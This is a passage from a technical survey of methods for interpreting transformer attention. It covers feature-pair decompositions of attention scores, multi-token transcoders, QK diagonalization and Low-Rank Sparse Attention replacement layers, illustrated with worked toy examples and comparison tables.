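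One query feature looked meaningless at first because it was active on a very large share of tokens. In the masked table, one of its strongest partners was a key feature active only on the marker that opens each text. Heads often attend to this marker when there is nothing useful to copy, so the query feature may turn several heads off. This explanation came from examining the pair, not from the texts that activate the query feature.

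Among randomly chosen features, Wynroe and Sharkey found one pair that links months to numbers that may be days of the month, and another that links invitations to subscribe to words about what is being offered. They warn that it is easy to find a pattern in the strongest examples of one feature, and probably easier with two. Many pairs remained "extremely opaque". They hadn't trained the method on other models. The full table grows with the product of the two dictionary sizes, which could become a problem in a larger model.

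A reader also worried that features might mix position with content. GPT-2 adds position to the residual stream, so a feature might represent something like "a name near the start of the text" and combine two reasons for attention under one label. The reader proposed measuring how much of each feature's variation is explained by position alone. Values near 0% or 100% would be reassuring, while values in between would confirm the mixing. This matters a good deal for role binding, since a model may track the items by their order.

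### Multiplying existing features through the QK weights

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, skip the pair training. They have a dictionary for everything that writes to the residual stream: SAEs for the word embeddings and the attention outputs, and transcoders for the MLP layers. At any point, the stream is therefore a sum of features from all earlier dictionaries, plus their errors $\varepsilon^S$ and a vector $p$ for the position:

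$$x = \sum_S \Big( \sum_i f^S_i\, d^S_i + \varepsilon^S \Big) + p$$

Here $S$ runs over the earlier dictionaries. The score splits into feature pairs as usual, except that the two features in a pair can come from different dictionaries.

Ge and colleagues first freeze the attention patterns and trace an output back to the features and tokens it came from. They then split the attention scores that matter for this path into feature pairs.

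One of their examples is a text in which "WebM" occurs twice. At the second "Web", induction head 5.1 attends to the first "M" and copies it. The leading terms in the score pair a "Web" feature at the destination with a feature at "M" that is active when the *previous* token is "Web". Head 2.2 had written this information to "M" earlier. The pair is the match that Kissane and colleagues had to infer when they described their induction features. It also picks out the right token, because an "M" without "Web" before it wouldn't have the key feature. This is a small example of a link that exists only in the given text, although it concerns only which words are adjacent.

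This approach falls short for head 1.1, in layer 1, which attends to square brackets whatever the current token is. Ge and colleagues trace this mainly to a bias of the head that is the same in every text. The source side has a readable feature but the destination side has none, so a list of feature pairs would miss the main reason for the attention.

Ge and colleagues also compared the two name orders of the indirect object task. When the answer comes after "and", a query feature for finding the item after "and" pairs with a key feature that marks it. When the answer comes before "and", both features differ, and the key feature marks a person or thing likely to be central to the text. The same heads are involved in both orders. These results fit well with the finding by Kissane and colleagues that layer 5 marks whether the repeated name came before or after "and", and show how such a marker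 could affect the choice of token. But they call their account of the two circuits non-rigorous and concede that results from particular texts may not generalise.

Using every earlier dictionary also produces many terms. The average L0 values that Ge and colleagues report for the attention and MLP layers before head 5.1 add up to about 555 active features per token, which gives a single score about 300,000 active pairs, not counting the word embeddings. Wynroe and Sharkey's score has about 200 to 400 active pairs even before masking. Ge and colleagues examine only the largest terms, which may leave out a good deal of a sum with so many small ones.

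One can also compute pair strengths without running the model on any text. An informal experiment did this for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, using a public SAE with about 16,000 features. Many of the strongest pairs matched a feature with itself. In one head, a feature labelled as conditional phrases had a strength of 0.328 with itself, and one labelled as technical terms had 0.322. The strengths between these two features were −0.327 and −0.324, depending on which was the query and which was the key.

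If the head used a single direction and the two features lay at opposite ends of it, we would expect four entries of nearly equal size. The table would then count one interaction four times. It also doesn't account for how strong the features usually are or whether they ever occur in the same text, which are the weaknesses that led Wynroe and Sharkey to train a mask. The experiment also left out position, and its author found many of the labels poor. A table like this is perhaps best used to suggest pairs to test on real texts.

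### Singular vectors of a head's QK matrix

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, don't use a learned dictionary at all. They take the directions from the head's own weights. To include the biases of queries and keys, they add a 1 to the end of every activation, written $\tilde x$, and enlarge $W_{QK}$ by one row and one column to a matrix $\Omega$. They then apply the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

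$$\Omega = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{head}} \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top, \qquad s(dst, src) = \sum_{k=1}^{d_{head}} \sigma_k\, \big(u_k^\top \tilde x_{dst}\big)\big(v_k^\top \tilde x_{src}\big)$$

The $u_k$ are mutually orthogonal, and so are the $v_k$. The singular value $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th term. Each query direction pairs with exactly one key direction, so a head in GPT-2 Small has 64 terms, which add up exactly to the score.

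Franco and Crovella hypothesize that only a few of these terms matter for any two tokens. They treat the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less as noise and keep the rest. Suppose the terms are 9, 5, 2, 1, −1 and −3, which add up to a score of 13. The four smallest sum to −1, and adding the 5 would make the sum positive. The rule keeps 9 and 5, whose sum of 14 is close to the real score.

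When a head gave more than half of its attention to one source token, the rule typically kept 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. Texts unrelated to the indirect object task gave similar results. The number of terms differs between heads in ways that make sense. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, mostly needs a single term. Head 8.6, an S-inhibition head, regularly uses the same six or so. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, uses many, as one would expect of a head that has to compare everything about two tokens.

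Franco and Crovella use the selected directions to trace a circuit. They measure how much each earlier head wrote along these directions at the source and destination tokens, keep the smallest set of heads that accounts for 70% of the total, and repeat the procedure for each of those heads. Selecting directions made head 8.6 stand out as a contributor to the name movers, whereas without the selection so many earlier heads seemed to contribute that the known connections were obscured.

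The trace started from three name movers, used 256 prompts, and agreed moderately well with the circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*. After Franco and Crovella kept only the most frequent connections, 52% of the heads in the trace belonged to the earlier circuit, and the trace included 69% of that circuit's heads. The differences aren't necessarily errors, since the trace also follows paths that the earlier study didn't examine, such as those that write information to the source token of a name mover. However, the trace leaves out the MLP layers.

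Interventions provide better evidence. Franco and Crovella removed or doubled what one head had written along another head's selected directions. With some exceptions, removal lowered the logit difference between the right and wrong names, and doubling raised it. When they intervened only on the later head's input, the changes to the activation were small, usually under 1% of its length. As a control, they changed the activation along randomly chosen singular vectors of the same head.

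Most of the directions have no labels. For name mover 9.9, Franco and Crovella found that the strength of the signal on the source side cleanly separated names from other words. This feature is much the same as Wynroe and Sharkey's "name" key, and it also doesn't distinguish John from Mary, since both are names.

Their selection rule also works on one score at a time, so it can keep a term that is equally large at every source token. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella replaced the raw score with *relative attention*, which measures how much more strongly a head attends to one source token than to the others on average. They look for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token if those components had not written to that subspace. This comes much closer to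 showing why the head attended to that token rather than another. They report that the method finds a circuit for a single prompt in one run of the model, and that it revealed a surprising degree of coordination between heads. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) presents an improved version.

### Sparse weights instead of sparse activations

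A paper from August 2026 applies a similar idea to the weights of queries and keys, although most of it concerns MLP layers. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate a weight matrix by the product of two matrices in which most entries are zero. Each step in between is a *unit*, which reads from a few entries of the activation and writes to a few entries of the output. The query and key are then sums over units, and the score in head $h$ splits into pairs of units:

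$$\frac{s_h(dst, src)}{\sqrt{64}} \approx \sum_{a,b} z_a(x_{dst})\, z_b(x_{src})\, \gamma^h_{ab}, \qquad \gamma^h_{ab} = \frac{\big(b^Q_{a,h}\big)^\top b^K_{b,h}}{\sqrt{64}}$$

The units read the $z$ values and write the $b$ vectors to the query and key. Few connections between the weights remain, but no mechanism switches a unit off when it isn't needed. An SAE instead has few active features, each connected to nearly every entry.

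Yan and colleagues selected the five pairs with the largest $\gamma$ in each of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads and tried them on three prompts. The clearest result came from head 9.3 on "When Mary gave John the book, he thanked". Replacing the query, key and value weights with their sparse versions barely changed this head's attention (mean KL divergence 0.04). Removing one query unit then raised the divergence to 2.5 and shifted most of the attention to the first word.

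The pair they examined lowers the score of "When" and raises that of most later words. It so resembles Wynroe and Sharkey's switch for the first token, and it doesn't explain a choice between Mary and John. Removing the query unit also removes all its pairs with other key units, so the experiment shows more clearly that the unit matters than that this pair does. Yan and colleagues describe it as a single selected case.

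### The same score, split in different ways

All of these methods break a score into rank-one terms, but a "pair" is something different in each.

| Method | What a pair consists of | Terms in one score | How the researchers select pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wynroe and Sharkey | Two features trained to rebuild the attention pattern | About 200–400 before masking | Mask trained on many texts |
| Ge and colleagues | Two features from dictionaries for earlier layers | About 300,000 for a head in layer 5 | Largest contributions on one text |
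| Franco and Crovella | A query direction and its only partner | 64 | Largest positive contributions for two tokens |
| Yan and colleagues | Two units from sparse weights | One for every pair of units | Largest weights, then tests on three prompts |

The choice affects the explanation even when the arithmetic is exact. Take the toy head from the beginning, which gives a score of 6 to token A because it is a personal name and a score of 6 to token B because it is a French word. Its two singular pieces split the scores as follows:

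| Singular piece | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|
| First ($\sigma$ = 3.26) | 3.4 | −3.7 |
| Second ($\sigma$ = 1.84) | 2.6 | 9.7 |
| Attention score | 6 | 6 |

The pieces add up to the right scores, but they no longer show the simple reasons for them. The query side of the first piece mixes "a name should come next" with *not* "the text is French", and its key side is a similar mixture. This happens because the singular vectors on each side must be at right angles to each other and each can have only one partner on the other side, while the features in the toy head don't fit these constraints. Franco and Crovella expect the same in real models because a head can respond to more than 64 features, and each feature would then be a combination of several singular vectors.

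A learned dictionary can avoid such mixtures, but it can also lack the feature that matters. In the box text, the 64 singular terms add up to the exact score for each label, so they must contain whatever makes a head give box Z a higher score than box O, though it may be hard to recognise there. With SAE features, the same information might appear as a readable feature, such as "the jam is in this box", or it might be left in the error term, where no list of pairs would show it.

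## 2025: Learning where information moves together with what is moved

The methods of 2024 treat the two halves of attention separately. SAEs on attention outputs describe what a layer writes, and feature pairs explain individual scores. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues on Anthropic's interpretability team tried to learn both halves together. They ask readers to treat their results like early experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automatic copy of the team's feed, dates the note April 28, 2025. The note has few exact numbers, so the size of most effects is only approximate.

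### Attention superposition

An MLP layer can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons. According to the *attention superposition* hypothesis, an attention layer does something similar with its heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) uses the term "attentional feature" for a relationship between pairs of tokens that corresponds to a combination of heads.

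The team's first toy model turned out to be a doubtful example. It was a one-layer transformer trained on *skip-trigrams*, rules of the form "A … B is followed by C". The rules all started with the same token, as in "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", so a single head couldn't represent them without errors. When there were more rules than heads, the model spread each rule over at least two heads.

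Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) reported that two heads can represent a large number of such rules with no errors. In the example, one head attends to the current token and promotes "mind" at every "in". The second head normally also attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output. If "keep" is in the text, the second head attends to "keep" instead and writes nothing, so the prediction "mind" remains. Trained models don't divide the work between heads this neatly, but the team was no longer certain that "superposition" was the best name for what these models do.

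A newer toy model in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), from January of that year, is a clearer case. It starts with five attention features, each with its own attention pattern $A_i$ and its own OV matrix $W_i$, all of them sparse. The patterns and the residual stream are random on every sample. The model has to reproduce the combined output of the five features with only two heads, and it learns how much of each feature to put in each head:

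$$A'_h = \sum_{i=1}^{5} m_{hi}\, A_i, \qquad W'_h = \sum_{i=1}^{5} m_{hi}\, W_i$$

The same numbers $m_{hi}$ mix the patterns and the OV matrices. Write $m_i$ for the pair of numbers that belongs to feature $i$. Multiplying out the output of the two heads then gives

$$\sum_h \sum_{src} A'_h(dst, src)\, W'_h\, x_{src} = \sum_i \sum_j \big(m_i^\top m_j\big) \sum_{src} A_i(dst, src)\, W_j\, x_{src}$$

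We want the terms with $i = j$, which copy a feature's information from the tokens that this feature attends to. The other terms are errors that copy one feature's information from tokens that another feature attends to. They would vanish if all the $m_i$ were at right angles to each other, but five vectors in a plane can't be. In a regular pentagon, for example, $m_i^\top m_j$ would be 0.31 for neighbouring features and −0.81 for the rest. The errors do little harm as long as the patterns and OV matrices are sparse, because most of the wrong combinations then copy nothing. A ReLU after the heads also removes negative errors.

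The model trained on this task arranged the five features in a geometry much like that of ordinary superposition. The superposition mostly disappeared when the OV matrices were dense.

This toy model is given its attention patterns and only has to mix them, whereas a real head must produce its pattern with its own QK weights and a softmax. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a small model that learns its own attention while solving several regression tasks at once. With enough heads, the model dedicates two to each task, but with three heads for two tasks, all three contribute to both. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) reports preliminary signs of superposition in another small transformer, whose heads look alike on average but can attend quite differently on a given sequence. Attention superposition can therefore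 arise in training, at least when heads are scarce, but how common it is in language models remains to be shown.

### A replacement layer with many simple heads

The most ambitious attempt by Jermyn and colleagues was the *attention replacement layer*, which has many more heads than the original attention layer and is trained to give the same outputs from the same inputs. Each head was meant to be one attention feature. Because each head has its own query and key weights, the layer could in principle explain why a head attends to a particular token as well as what information the head copies from it.

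For the heads to be readable, they also have to be simple, meaning that their QK and OV circuits should have low rank. Rank is awkward to minimise directly because it only changes in whole steps. Jermyn and colleagues used the *nuclear norm*, the sum of a matrix's singular values, and settled on this penalty for each head:

$$\big[\,\lVert W_{QK}\rVert_{nuc}\; \lVert W_{OV}\rVert_{nuc}\,\big]^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

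The limits on $\beta$ follow from a small calculation. Suppose all the singular values are one, so that the nuclear norm equals the rank. Two unrelated skip-trigrams have a total penalty of $(2 \cdot 2)^\beta$ if they share a head of rank two, and $1 + 1 = 2$ if each has its own head of rank one. An induction head might use ten directions to find the match and ten to copy the content, for a penalty of $(10 \cdot 10)^\beta$. Splitting it into ten heads that all find the same match and copy one direction each gives a total penalty of $10 \cdot 10^\beta$.

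| $\beta$ | Two skip-trigrams, one head | Two skip-trigrams, two heads | Induction, one head | Induction, ten heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2 | 6.3 | 25 |
| 0.75 | 2.8 | 2 | 32 | 56 |
| 1.1 | 4.6 | 2 | 158 | 126 |

The penalty favours merging the unrelated rules when $\beta$ = 0.4 and breaking up a single behaviour when $\beta$ = 1.1. Only the middle value gives the right answer in both cases. The nuclear norm takes a lot of computation, but a penalty on the squared entries of $W_Q$ and $W_K$ has the same minima and takes much less.

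The trained layers contained heads for specific skip-trigrams and heads that seemed to perform induction. But the results were always somewhat messy, and Jermyn and colleagues suspect that they hadn't optimised the training well. They had trouble scaling to large numbers of heads, faced many choices of loss function and settings, and had no clear metric for comparing versions. They still think the approach could probably work, though not easily. Also in April 2025, *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues) presented a replacement layer with thousands of narrow heads.

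### Multi-token transcoders

After work on the replacement layer stalled, Jermyn and colleagues turned to simpler experiments on separate parts of the problem. The most useful result was the *multi-token transcoder* (MTC). It learns what information to move and which heads move it, but takes the heads' attention patterns from the original model.

An MTC works in three steps. An encoder, much like that of an SAE, reads each source token and computes the strength of every feature there:

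$$f_i(src) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i^\top x_{src} + c_i\big)$$

Each feature also has a *head loading vector*, a learned list of one number $w_{ih}$ per head. These numbers combine the existing attention patterns into a pattern for that feature. An extra entry, $w_{i0}$, lets a feature stay at its own token, with $I(dst, src)$ equal to one if the two tokens are the same and zero otherwise:

$$B_i(dst, src) = w_{i0}\, I(dst, src) + \sum_h w_{ih}\, A_h(dst, src)$$

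The MTC then carries the strengths along this pattern and decodes them at the destination:

$$\hat y_{dst} = b + \sum_i \Big(\sum_{src} B_i(dst, src)\, f_i(src)\Big)\, d_i$$

Training minimises the squared error between $\hat y$ and the real output, plus a penalty on active features and another that prevents dead ones. The target can be the output of the attention layer alone or the residual stream after the whole layer, in which case a single feature can represent attention and MLP computation combined.

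Suppose the jam is in box Z, and a feature for the label Z has a strength of 2 at the token "Z". From the last token, two heads attend to "Z" with weights of 0.6 and 0.5, and the feature's loadings on them are 1 and 0.8. The combined weight is 0.6 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1, so the feature arrives with a strength of 2. If the jam is in box O instead, the heads attend to "O", and a feature for that label arrives. Both features can be active at their source tokens in both texts, with the same loadings. The difference between the answers comes entirely from the patterns $A_h$, which the MTC doesn't explain.

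Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features on an 18-layer transformer. Many features had clean attention patterns. One attends to whatever breaks a regularity, such as a 2 in a long list of 1s. Another tracks negative sentiment that is about to be negated, and its output changes sign where the sentiment flips. Many features attend to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which is possible because the loadings can be negative. The researchers don't know what these features are for, but suggest that they could detect changes from one token to the next, as edge detectors do in images.

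Features with similar loadings often had related meanings. The induction features relied mostly on heads already known to perform induction. Other groups were for delimiters, position within a sentence, and induction in code. Features in such a group share an attention pattern and differ only in what they copy. The group sizes followed a smooth power law, whereas Jermyn and colleagues had expected many small groups for skip-trigrams, which copy one direction, and a few large ones for induction, which copies many. Attention features therefore don't seem to fall into narrow and broad types.

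### Features that span heads and layers

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a version of the MTC in which each feature could use only one head. At the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse and much more often connected seemingly unrelated tokens. Jermyn and colleagues describe these results as a moderate update towards the attention superposition hypothesis.

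The gap could also have other causes. If two induction heads copy the same words, the restricted MTC needs two features where the full MTC needs one, even if each head can be understood on its own. The odd connections could come from heads that perform several tasks. A feature limited to one such head has to use that head's whole attention pattern, including the parts that serve other tasks, while a feature that combines several heads can cancel some of those parts.

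Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that a head can have several tasks without superposition. They describe a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that attends from "776" to "1" in "1776", from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and from one line break to an earlier one. Because a head writes in many directions, later layers can distinguish these tasks from its output alone. A single neuron can't do this because it writes in only one direction.

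A year after the MTC experiments, Luger and colleagues still suspect that some attention features are spread over several heads, but say they have no confirmed example in a real language model. They are looking for a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head but clear when several are viewed together. He and colleagues estimate that about 25% of their learned units are spread over several heads, but that doesn't show that these units are hard to interpret in one head and clear across several. The case for attention superposition in real models therefore rests mainly on how much better the decompositions get when features can use several heads.

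Jermyn and colleagues also looked for features that span layers. They trained SAEs on the concatenated value vectors of the heads in layer 4, in layer 10, and in both layers together. At the same normalised error, the two-layer SAE used about half as many active features as the two separate SAEs combined. With the same number of active features, its normalised error was about 0.3 lower.

We would expect a saving of one half if nearly every feature active in one layer had a counterpart in the other, so that a single feature could describe both. But the researchers picked these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads, and other layers may have less in common. The comparison also depends on how they normalised the error. They added the errors of the two separate SAEs and divided by $\sqrt{2}$. If each error is a fraction of the layer's variance and the two layers vary equally,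 the right divisor is 2, and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ overstates the separate SAEs' error by about 40%. With other ways of normalising, $\sqrt{2}$ would be correct.

### Whether "where" and "what" belong together

A head's QK and OV circuits are separate in the equations, but a trained model may still coordinate them, so that certain information usually travels along certain attention patterns. Jermyn and colleagues call this coupling. If it exists, a method that learns where information moves together with what is moved should do better than one that finds features first and moves them afterwards.

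The researchers first compared MTC features with ordinary SAE features, moving each SAE feature through whichever head moved it most in the given text. The MTC features looked slightly cleaner. The SAE features were at a disadvantage because each could use only one head at a time, but they could also change heads from text to text, which MTC features can't do. The researchers consider the result weak evidence for coupling.

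In another test, they trained one model on two tasks, alternating between them on the same texts. An encoder and a decoder learned to reconstruct activations, as in an SAE. A second decoder learned to move the encoder's features, each through one head, but this task did not train the encoder. The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those of a one-head MTC trained in the usual way, and many attended broadly or had several unrelated meanings. This version did somewhat better than the one-head MTC when very few features were active and the error was large, but was about equal or substantially worse everywhere else.

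This is better evidence because it includes measurements and limits both versions to one head, but it doesn't isolate the effect of coupling. An SAE has to represent everything in the activation, including information that this layer never moves, while an MTC can use its whole dictionary for what the layer does move. That difference alone could explain some of the MTC's advantage. The groups of features with the same head loadings also show that any coupling is loose, because one attention pattern can carry many different kinds of content.

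Jermyn and colleagues conclude that where information moves and what is moved are likely coupled, and that researchers should study them jointly. That seems like a reasonable method. For the box text, though, coupling would help explain only the general rule that a certain group of heads moves box labels. It wouldn't explain why those heads select Z.

### Why they preferred MTCs to SAEs on attention outputs

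Jermyn and colleagues also trained SAEs on attention outputs and, like Kissane and colleagues, found broadly interpretable features. They added these features to attribution graphs, which until then had summed over all paths through the attention heads. The graphs then showed the layer and token at which attention had acted. This helped less than they had hoped, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

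They see two further disadvantages of output SAEs compared with MTCs. The heads behind an output feature can change from text to text, whereas an MTC feature has fixed loadings. An output feature also has a strength only at the destination token, so a researcher can't look up the source tokens on which it is active. Direct feature attribution can recover the source tokens, but it has to be rerun for each text. However, output SAEs are easier to train, because they need only one token's activation at a time, while an MTC needs the whole text.

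Despite the advantages of MTCs, Kamath and colleagues chose SAEs on the residual stream for their attribution graphs in July 2025. They had also considered MTCs and output SAEs, but with either method, errors built up from layer to layer until error terms dominated the graphs.

### QK diagonalization

Of these methods, only the replacement layer can in principle explain how an attention pattern forms. Jermyn and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question, where all the interesting logic is in how the model chooses which answer to attend to. They therefore started work on *QK diagonalization*, a method for attention scores.

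The method sends a head's query and key vectors through two separate encoders. These produce equally long lists of query features $f_i$ and key features $g_i$. Query feature $i$ then interacts *only* with key feature $i$:

$$\hat s(dst, src) = \sum_i f_i(q_{dst})\; g_i(k_{src})$$

Only the diagonal remains in a table of all the possible pairs, which explains the name. Training penalises the squared error between the softmax of these scores and the head's real attention pattern. It also penalises the strengths of the query and key features and the products of those strengths. In a version for a whole layer, each pair also has a learned weight for every head, so one pair can contribute to several attention patterns. The researchers also tried predicting the patterns directly, without the softmax.

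A diagonal method pairs each query feature with a single key feature, so with dictionaries the size of Wynroe and Sharkey's it has 2,400 pairs per head instead of 5.76 million possible ones. Franco and Crovella's singular vectors also have one partner each, but the learned features can outnumber the head's dimensions and don't have to be at right angles.

In exchange, a feature that interacts with several others has to appear more than once or be part of a mixture. In the toy head, "the text is French" raises the score of French words and lowers the score of personal names. A diagonal method could pair it with a single key feature for "French word but not a personal name". This pair reproduces both scores and is still readable, but mixtures could become hard to name when a feature has more partners.

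The results were mixed. With these rank-one pairs, Jermyn and colleagues struggled to get the normalised error of the attention pattern under about 0.25 while keeping L0 well below the head dimension. The singular value decomposition gives the exact score with as many terms as the head dimension, so a sparse method that needs nearly that many gains little.

In almost every version the researchers tried, removing all but about a thousand induction features hardly changed the error, however many other features there were. When they trained on a single head, these other features were usually dead or almost never active. When they trained on all heads and allowed weights of either sign, the other features were active but cancelled each other out, half raising the scores and half lowering them.

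The induction features were usually easy to interpret, and many matched more than repeated words. Some matched surnames, some syllables in words starting with C or K, and others words for directions. This is an advance on output SAEs, whose induction features have no component that describes the match.

Jermyn and colleagues suggest that the overall fit was poor either because a reasonable number of rank-one pairs can't capture how attention patterns form, or because something was wrong with the training. They suspect the rank-one architecture, because adding features at the same L0 didn't reduce the error, whereas in autoencoders it does. When they wrote the note, they were moving on to higher-rank features.

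Any score is a sum of rank-one terms, so rank one is an obstacle only when many of these terms must be active at once. Checking whether the current word occurred before can be split into one pair per word, with only one pair active at a time. Comparing two things that vary by degree may need many directions every time. This would explain why induction worked and little else did.

However, the features that cancelled out suggest a training problem. They increased L0, which the training penalises, without reducing the error, so effective training should have removed them. Jermyn and colleagues also find this puzzling, and they hadn't been working on the method for long.

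Comparisons with other methods give their view some support but don't settle it. Wynroe and Sharkey's rank-one pairs reproduced attention patterns well enough to pass a lenient test, but before masking, each score had far more active pairs than the head has dimensions. He et al. found that their replacement layer got significantly worse as they reduced the dimension of its QK circuits. As of 2026, Luger et al. still suspect that sums of rank-one heads can't approximate every real head well. They think most attention features might have a rank of two to six, which would be manageable, but some could need nearly the full head dimension.

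In a feature of higher rank, the encoders produce short vectors instead of single numbers, and the score is their dot product:

$$\hat s(dst, src) = \sum_i \big(E^Q_i\, q_{dst}\big)^{\!\top} \big(E^K_i\, k_{src}\big)$$

Such a feature is appealing for role binding because it could compare the object in the question with the object stored at each label, whatever the objects are. For example, it could use "jam" if an earlier layer had written that into the activation at "Z". Rank-one pairs would need a separate match for the jam, the hat and every other object. But the larger feature is harder to explain, because a researcher has to work out what the two vectors represent and which differences between them matter.

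Later work by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, still uses rank-one pieces. It splits the weight matrices of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter model into pieces that can span several heads. Query and key pieces don't have fixed partners, so the method avoids the diagonal restriction. The researchers call the result perhaps the first satisfying decomposition of attention computations that involve several heads. On average, the model needed 205 of about 10,000 live pieces per token, counting both attention and MLP layers. With only the pieces that the method marked as needed, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02. The original model had reached that level after roughly 8 to 12% of its training, so the pieces miss a good deal of what it learned.

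## 2025–2026: Low-Rank Sparse Attention as a replacement layer

*Low-Rank Sparse Attention* (Lorsa) is a replacement layer that He and colleagues introduced in April 2025. Like the replacement layer of Jermyn and colleagues, it computes its attention patterns with its own query and key weights. He and colleagues trained a Lorsa layer for every attention layer of Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B, language models with 160 million and 8 billion parameters. Their paper appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

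### How a Lorsa layer computes its output

A Lorsa layer reads the same activations as the attention layer it replaces. Each head $h$ has one value direction $w_{V,h}$ and one output direction $w_{O,h}$. It gets its attention pattern $A_{g(h)}$ from a QK circuit $g(h)$, which it shares with other heads. The head first reduces each source token to a single number, then adds up these numbers according to the attention pattern:

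$$v_h(src) = w_{V,h}^\top x_{src}, \qquad z_h(dst) = \sum_{src} A_{g(h)}(dst, src)\; v_h(src)$$

The result, $z_h$, is the head's strength at the destination token. Every head computes one, but the layer keeps only the $K$ largest at each destination and drops the rest. Each remaining head then writes along its output direction:

$$\hat y_{dst} = \sum_{h\, \in\, \mathrm{Top}K(dst)} z_h(dst)\; w_{O,h}$$

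Training minimises only the squared error between $\hat y$ and the original layer's output. To keep the heads simple, He and colleagues fix the width of the OV circuit and the number of active heads in advance, whereas Jermyn and colleagues used penalties.

The output side of a Lorsa layer works like an SAE, with the output directions as its decoder and the strengths $z_h$ as its feature strengths. But an SAE computes its strengths from the attention output it rebuilds, while a Lorsa layer has to compute them from the source tokens.

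He and colleagues trained on 800 million tokens of text per model, in passages of 256 tokens for Pythia and 1,024 for Llama.

| Per layer | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token ($K$) | 64 | 128 |
| Separate Lorsa QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Dimension of each QK circuit | 64 | 128 |
| Dimension of each OV circuit | 1 | 1 |
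| Weights, original layer | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Weights, Lorsa layer | 18 million | 512 million |

### The z pattern

The formula for $z_h$ is a sum over source tokens, and He et al. call its terms, $A_{g(h)}(dst, src)\, v_h(src)$, the head's *z pattern*. Suppose a head that promotes the word "you" gives a weight of 0.8 to an earlier "you", whose value is 10, and a weight of 0.2 to "the", whose value is 0. The head's strength is 8, all from "you". A token can therefore get a lot of attention and still be missing from the z pattern if its value is 0.

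Direct feature attribution also splits a feature's strength by source token, but each token's share sums the contributions of all the original heads. If "you" contributes 3 to an SAE feature, 2 of that may come through one head and 1 through another, and the two heads may have attended to "you" for different reasons. In a Lorsa layer, the whole contribution comes through one head's attention pattern, so a researcher who wants to know why the head attended to "you" has only one score to decompose.

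Like direct feature attribution, the z pattern takes the attention weights as given. Those weights also belong to the replacement layer, which learned to match only the original layer's output, not its attention patterns. If the word "box" and the label after it both encode that the box is Z, a Lorsa head could read this from one while the original model reads it from the other, and the outputs would be the same.

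### Only the OV circuit is low-rank

"Low-rank" in Lorsa's name refers to the OV circuit, which has rank one. The QK circuits keep the dimension of the original heads, 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama. He et al. write that one-dimensional QK and OV circuits would be ideal, but performance fell sharply when the QK dimension was smaller than in the original heads.

Giving each of thousands of heads its own full-width QK circuit would take far too many weights, so 64 heads share one in Pythia and 128 share one in Llama. In Pythia, each head's value and output directions have $2d$ weights, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. The shared QK circuit has $2 \cdot 64 \cdot d$ weights, or $2d$ per head. This brings the total to $4d$ per head, the same as if each head had its own one-dimensional QK circuit.

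In their experiment on Pythia-160M, He and colleagues kept the number of weights per head constant, which made the comparison between QK dimensions fair. Layers with narrower QK circuits therefore had more of them, and fewer heads shared each one. These layers still did much worse than layers with fewer, 64-dimensional circuits. This fits the difficulty Jermyn and colleagues had in reproducing attention patterns from rank-one pairs. But every head in a layer had the same QK dimension, so the experiment can't show how many heads need all 64 dimensions. Even if only a minority do, narrowing every circuit could hurt the whole layer.

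The attention score of a Lorsa head is a sum of up to 64 rank-one terms, each of which may combine several features, so a head is not a single query-key feature pair. He and colleagues describe each head as one "atomic feature-feature interaction" between tokens. That description fits the head's OV circuit, which reads one direction at the source token and writes one at the destination.

Heads that share a QK circuit attend to the same tokens with the same weights and differ only in what they copy. He and colleagues point out that such a group is almost an ordinary attention head, except that the layer can switch each output direction on or off separately. The heads in a group often had related functions, much as Jermyn and colleagues found for features with similar head loadings. But in some groups the heads had no clear connection, which suggests that one QK circuit can still serve several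 unrelated purposes. He and colleagues acknowledge that sharing QK circuits raises doubts about whether the heads can be understood independently.

In the box text, one Lorsa head might copy the label Z and another the label O, both with the same QK circuit. Like the descriptions of a multi-token transcoder's features, the descriptions of these heads would fit the answers but not mention the jam. A researcher would still have to find the information about the jam in the shared circuit.

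He and colleagues also checked whether Lorsa simply copies the original model's QK circuits. The table shows the unexplained variance in the layer's output for each version.

| Lorsa's query and key weights | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| Random at the start, then trained | 11.3% |
| Copied from the original heads, then trained | 11.2% |
| Copied from the original heads and frozen | 12.4% |

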